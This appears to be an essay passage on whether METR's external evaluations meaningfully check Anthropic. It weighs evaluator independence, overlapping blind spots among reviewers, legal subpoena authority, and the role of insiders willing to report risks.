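One objection to checks is that they only move the problem, because inspectors need good character too. Gyges (2026) makes this objection about METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with "No." METR has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if the rules for financial auditors applied.

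These are real defects, though METR did publish an unwelcome finding about Anthropic two months later. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also says the organization takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

Relying on checks still requires trustworthy people, as the objection says, but it requires much less of them than relying on character does. A scientist who refuses to build a weapon may give up her career and the problem that fascinates her most, while an evaluator who reports an unfavorable result is doing her job and may improve her reputation. One check can also catch what another misses. If three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a misleading statement, at least one will notice it almost nine times in ten, provided that they don't share blind spots. Reviewers probably do share some if they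 have the same office and friends as the people they review, or if they all depend on the same company for access.

The best remedy is legal authority. A bank, for example, can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their questions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. Elected officials have their own interests, but those interests differ from a laboratory's.

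Character still matters to all of this. METR's researchers depended on Anthropic employees to explain what the internal figures meant, and someone at the company had to write in the private report that the speed-up might exceed two. Outsiders can't ask about a danger they have never heard of, so someone inside has to notice it and be willing to mention it. Executives also have to accept limits that they could evade or lobby against. Anthropic accepted such a limit when it gave up its veto over METR's reports. Probably far more people can do these things than could do what Rotblat did. An engineer can help by telling an evaluator that a safety test looks wrong, even if she keeps working on the model.
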